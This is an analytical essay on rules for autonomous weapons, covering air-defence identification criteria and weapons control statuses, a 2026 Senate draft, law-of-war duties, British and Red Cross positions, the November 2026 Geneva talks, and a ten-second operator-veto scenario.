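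The protection that weapons tight gives a pilot depends largely on the identification criteria, which commanders write for each operation. These criteria may let a crew declare an object hostile because of its speed, its course, where it took off or its failure to answer IFF. If the computer has already labelled a jet as a missile, the jet may meet the criteria, and weapons tight then does little to protect the pilot. Even weapons hold might not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew thought a missile was heading for their radar and fired in self-defence.

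Commanders also decide who may give permission to fire. Under centralised control, a headquarters must approve each engagement, while under decentralised control a battery may fire without asking unless the headquarters stops it. A battery that loses contact with its headquarters may have to act alone. American doctrine calls this "autonomous" operation, even if a person makes every decision.

When a headquarters and a battery share a better picture, the headquarters can give the battery more freedom because it knows that both have the same tracks. A better picture can also support more restraint, since crews who identify attackers sooner can more safely operate under weapons tight. A commander with a poor picture and missiles on the way may have to order weapons free, which gives crews more freedom partly because they know less. Air-defence doctrine therefore has no general rule that better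 awareness justifies more delegation. The restrictions on Patriot after 2003 show that commanders can also withdraw authority when they stop trusting the picture.

### The Senate's version

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them as an attempt to spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires.

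Operators would need adequate monitoring data and the ability to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would turn the existing review process into law and require realistic testing against enemies who adapt.

It would also create an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful part for settling the argument about machines and people. If the repository also recorded the cases in which crews noticed a false track and held fire, engineers could estimate how often the machine was wrong and how often crews caught its errors. Records of target selection would also have helped the investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown in Iraq.

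The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Wider use and stricter testing are compatible if the testers can keep up, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds.

It is unclear how far the bill had got by December. The committee's draft would also set up a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon has been planning its own since September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November scheduled December talks with Congress about the new command's powers and allowed for the possibility that no legislation would pass. This suggests that the committee's draft had not become law by the end of November. The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027 in any case.

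### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

All these rules operate within the law of war. Its main duties for attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as customary law. An "attack" includes violence in defence, so the duties also apply to a battery protecting a port.

Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that this presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A similar presumption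 covers objects that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. It helps less with an unidentified aircraft, because the attacker doesn't yet know whether it is the kind that normally carries civilians.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. This question can arise even when the target is a real attacker. If a defender shoots down a drone over an apartment block, the falling wreckage could kill people there, while firing ten seconds later might drop it in the sea.

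Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that reduce civilian harm. They must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The protocol's wording is slightly weaker for fighting at sea and in the air, where it requires "all reasonable precautions".

States have defined feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking military and humanitarian needs into account. Better technology can therefore increase the precautions that the law requires. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes had to search a printed timetable in a dark room to check for a scheduled flight. If a network can now match a flight plan to a track in two seconds, skipping that check is much harder to excuse.

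The same duty to choose weapons that reduce civilian harm can also favour automation. If a commander could choose between two equally effective weapons, and good evidence showed that the more automated one hit fewer civilians in that kind of attack, the commander would have a strong reason to use it. Evidence of better tracking would not be enough by itself.

The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply to a weapon that nobody is watching, because it is unclear to whom a mistake should "become apparent". Critics of autonomous weapons conclude that a person must be present. Defenders can reply that a commander may comply by choosing a weapon that keeps checking the target and can turn away. This is plausible for a drone that can recognise a white flag, but less so for an interceptor whose seeker homes on whatever it finds.

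The rule of distinction is meant to protect civilians. It does not protect friendly forces from each other, so the Patriot crew that killed two British airmen did not break it. Directive 3000.09 partly fills this gap by defining unintended engagements to include the use of force against anyone the commander did not intend to attack.

### Britain, the Red Cross and the case for existing law

British policy is about as flexible as American policy. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry thought real-time supervision might sometimes restrict performance unnecessarily.

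The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as a guardian of the law of war, asked states in 2021 to adopt much stricter, binding rules. These would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand and predict. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the types of target, where and for how long the weapon operates, and its use near civilians. They would also require that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

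The texts would probably treat three of the weapons discussed so far as follows:

| Weapon | US directive | British policy | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles | Lawful use permitted, usually without senior review | Permitted with suitable limits | Permitted with limits and supervision |
| Battery that fires automatically at aircraft near air lanes | Permitted, possibly without senior review | Depends on the context | Hard to permit, because civilians are nearby |
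| Drone that chooses people to attack | Permitted after senior review | Depends on the context | Banned |

The proposal's ban on targeting people has no exception for better sensing, so even a drone that identified soldiers perfectly would be unlawful. This fits the view that letting machines decide to kill is wrong in itself, but it also reflects a practical worry about soldiers who surrender or are wounded.

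Some governments, including Russia and the United States, have argued that existing law is sufficient. It already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and a ban might rule out weapons that would have spared some civilians. They can also point out that existing rules would have protected the school in Minab if planners had checked what the building was.

This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum. It is less convincing about enforcement, because words such as "feasible" and "excessive" leave most of the decision to the attacker. That vagueness matters a great deal if the law is the only limit on a system, which has become a more practical concern in the United States. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has moved toward requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon also took what the association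 calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic when the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

### What states decided in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty has 128 parties. They make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

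At the review conference of November 2026, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker over the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

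States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". An expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Løvold, who favors a treaty, concludes that supporters will have to pursue one elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did that in 1997, but Russia, China and the United States never joined the resulting treaty.

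After Presidents Trump and Xi met that month, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control". But Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement included the agreement on military decisions.

### Ten seconds and one display

None of these commitments specifies how much a person must know or do. Suppose the object approaching the port appears on a single display that combines data from several sensors and labels it a hostile drone. The operator has completed the required training and has ten seconds to veto the shot.

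On a lenient reading, this satisfies the American rules. Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time and requires no second source of information. People used their judgment earlier, when they chose the identification criteria, set the weapons control status and switched the system on. The operator can still stop the engagement, which is what the directive means by an operator-supervised weapon. British policy would probably allow the same arrangement, since setting limits in advance can count as human involvement.

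A strict reading interprets the rules by their purpose. The directive requires displays that let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The experiments on human review suggest that many operators who saw only the machine's label would approve it even if it was wrong. If checking a flight plan or asking another unit could have corrected the label in time, the commander may also have failed to take a feasible precaution.

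The lenient reading is probably closer to how the Pentagon would apply its own words. It is also reasonable during a salvo of ballistic missiles, when more checking could lead to deaths and few other objects look like the missiles. The strict reading is more convincing for a single unidentified aircraft in airspace that airliners use.

Why the operator has only ten seconds also matters. If the object has just come over the horizon, no more time was available. But if the network detected it 90 seconds away and the software showed it to the operator only for the last ten, the designers took away 80 seconds in which a person could have called the airport or asked another unit. In that case, a better sensor network would have given the defenders more time, but none of it would have reached the operator.

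The military could test whether human review catches a machine's mistakes. Examiners could show trained operators 100 tracks, 20 of them wrongly labelled, with ten seconds for each, and count how many errors the operators caught and how many attacks on real threats they wrongly blocked. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in exercising judgment, but it sets no passing score for such a test, so an operator who caught none of the 20 errors could still be certified.
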